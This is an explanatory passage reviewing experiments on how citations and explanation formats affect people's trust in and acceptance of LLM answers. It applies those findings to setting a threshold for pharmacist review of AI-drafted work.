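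The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer. They gave higher ratings to answers with citations, even when the links came from other people's questions, although valid links did better. Answers with five links were trusted no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and even hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. Since most readers won't notice a false citation, software has to verify quotations before they appear.

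Arguments on both sides may help more than a one-sided explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, that most of them could not solve themselves. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy figures:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
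|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

In this table, only the two-sided arguments clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. The paper calls them the only format that genuinely improved people's judgment, but participants who saw the full reasoning judged the same share of answers correctly (60.4%). With 25 people per group, the differences are too small to be conclusive.

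Other recent experiments found little benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose during the task anyway. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that neutral explanations made people follow predictions more often, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect.

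These results also affect the threshold for sending a case to a person. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rejected only 23% of the wrong answers when the answers came with both an explanation and sources. If a pharmacist caught errors at that rate, the threshold for a review that costs 5 would rise from 0.05 to about 0.22. The participants also rejected 20% of the right answers, and the formula does not count those mistakes. A pharmacist with the whole record should do much better than members of the public answering questions chosen for their difficulty. The hospital can measure the pharmacist's rate by adding test letters with known errors to the queue.
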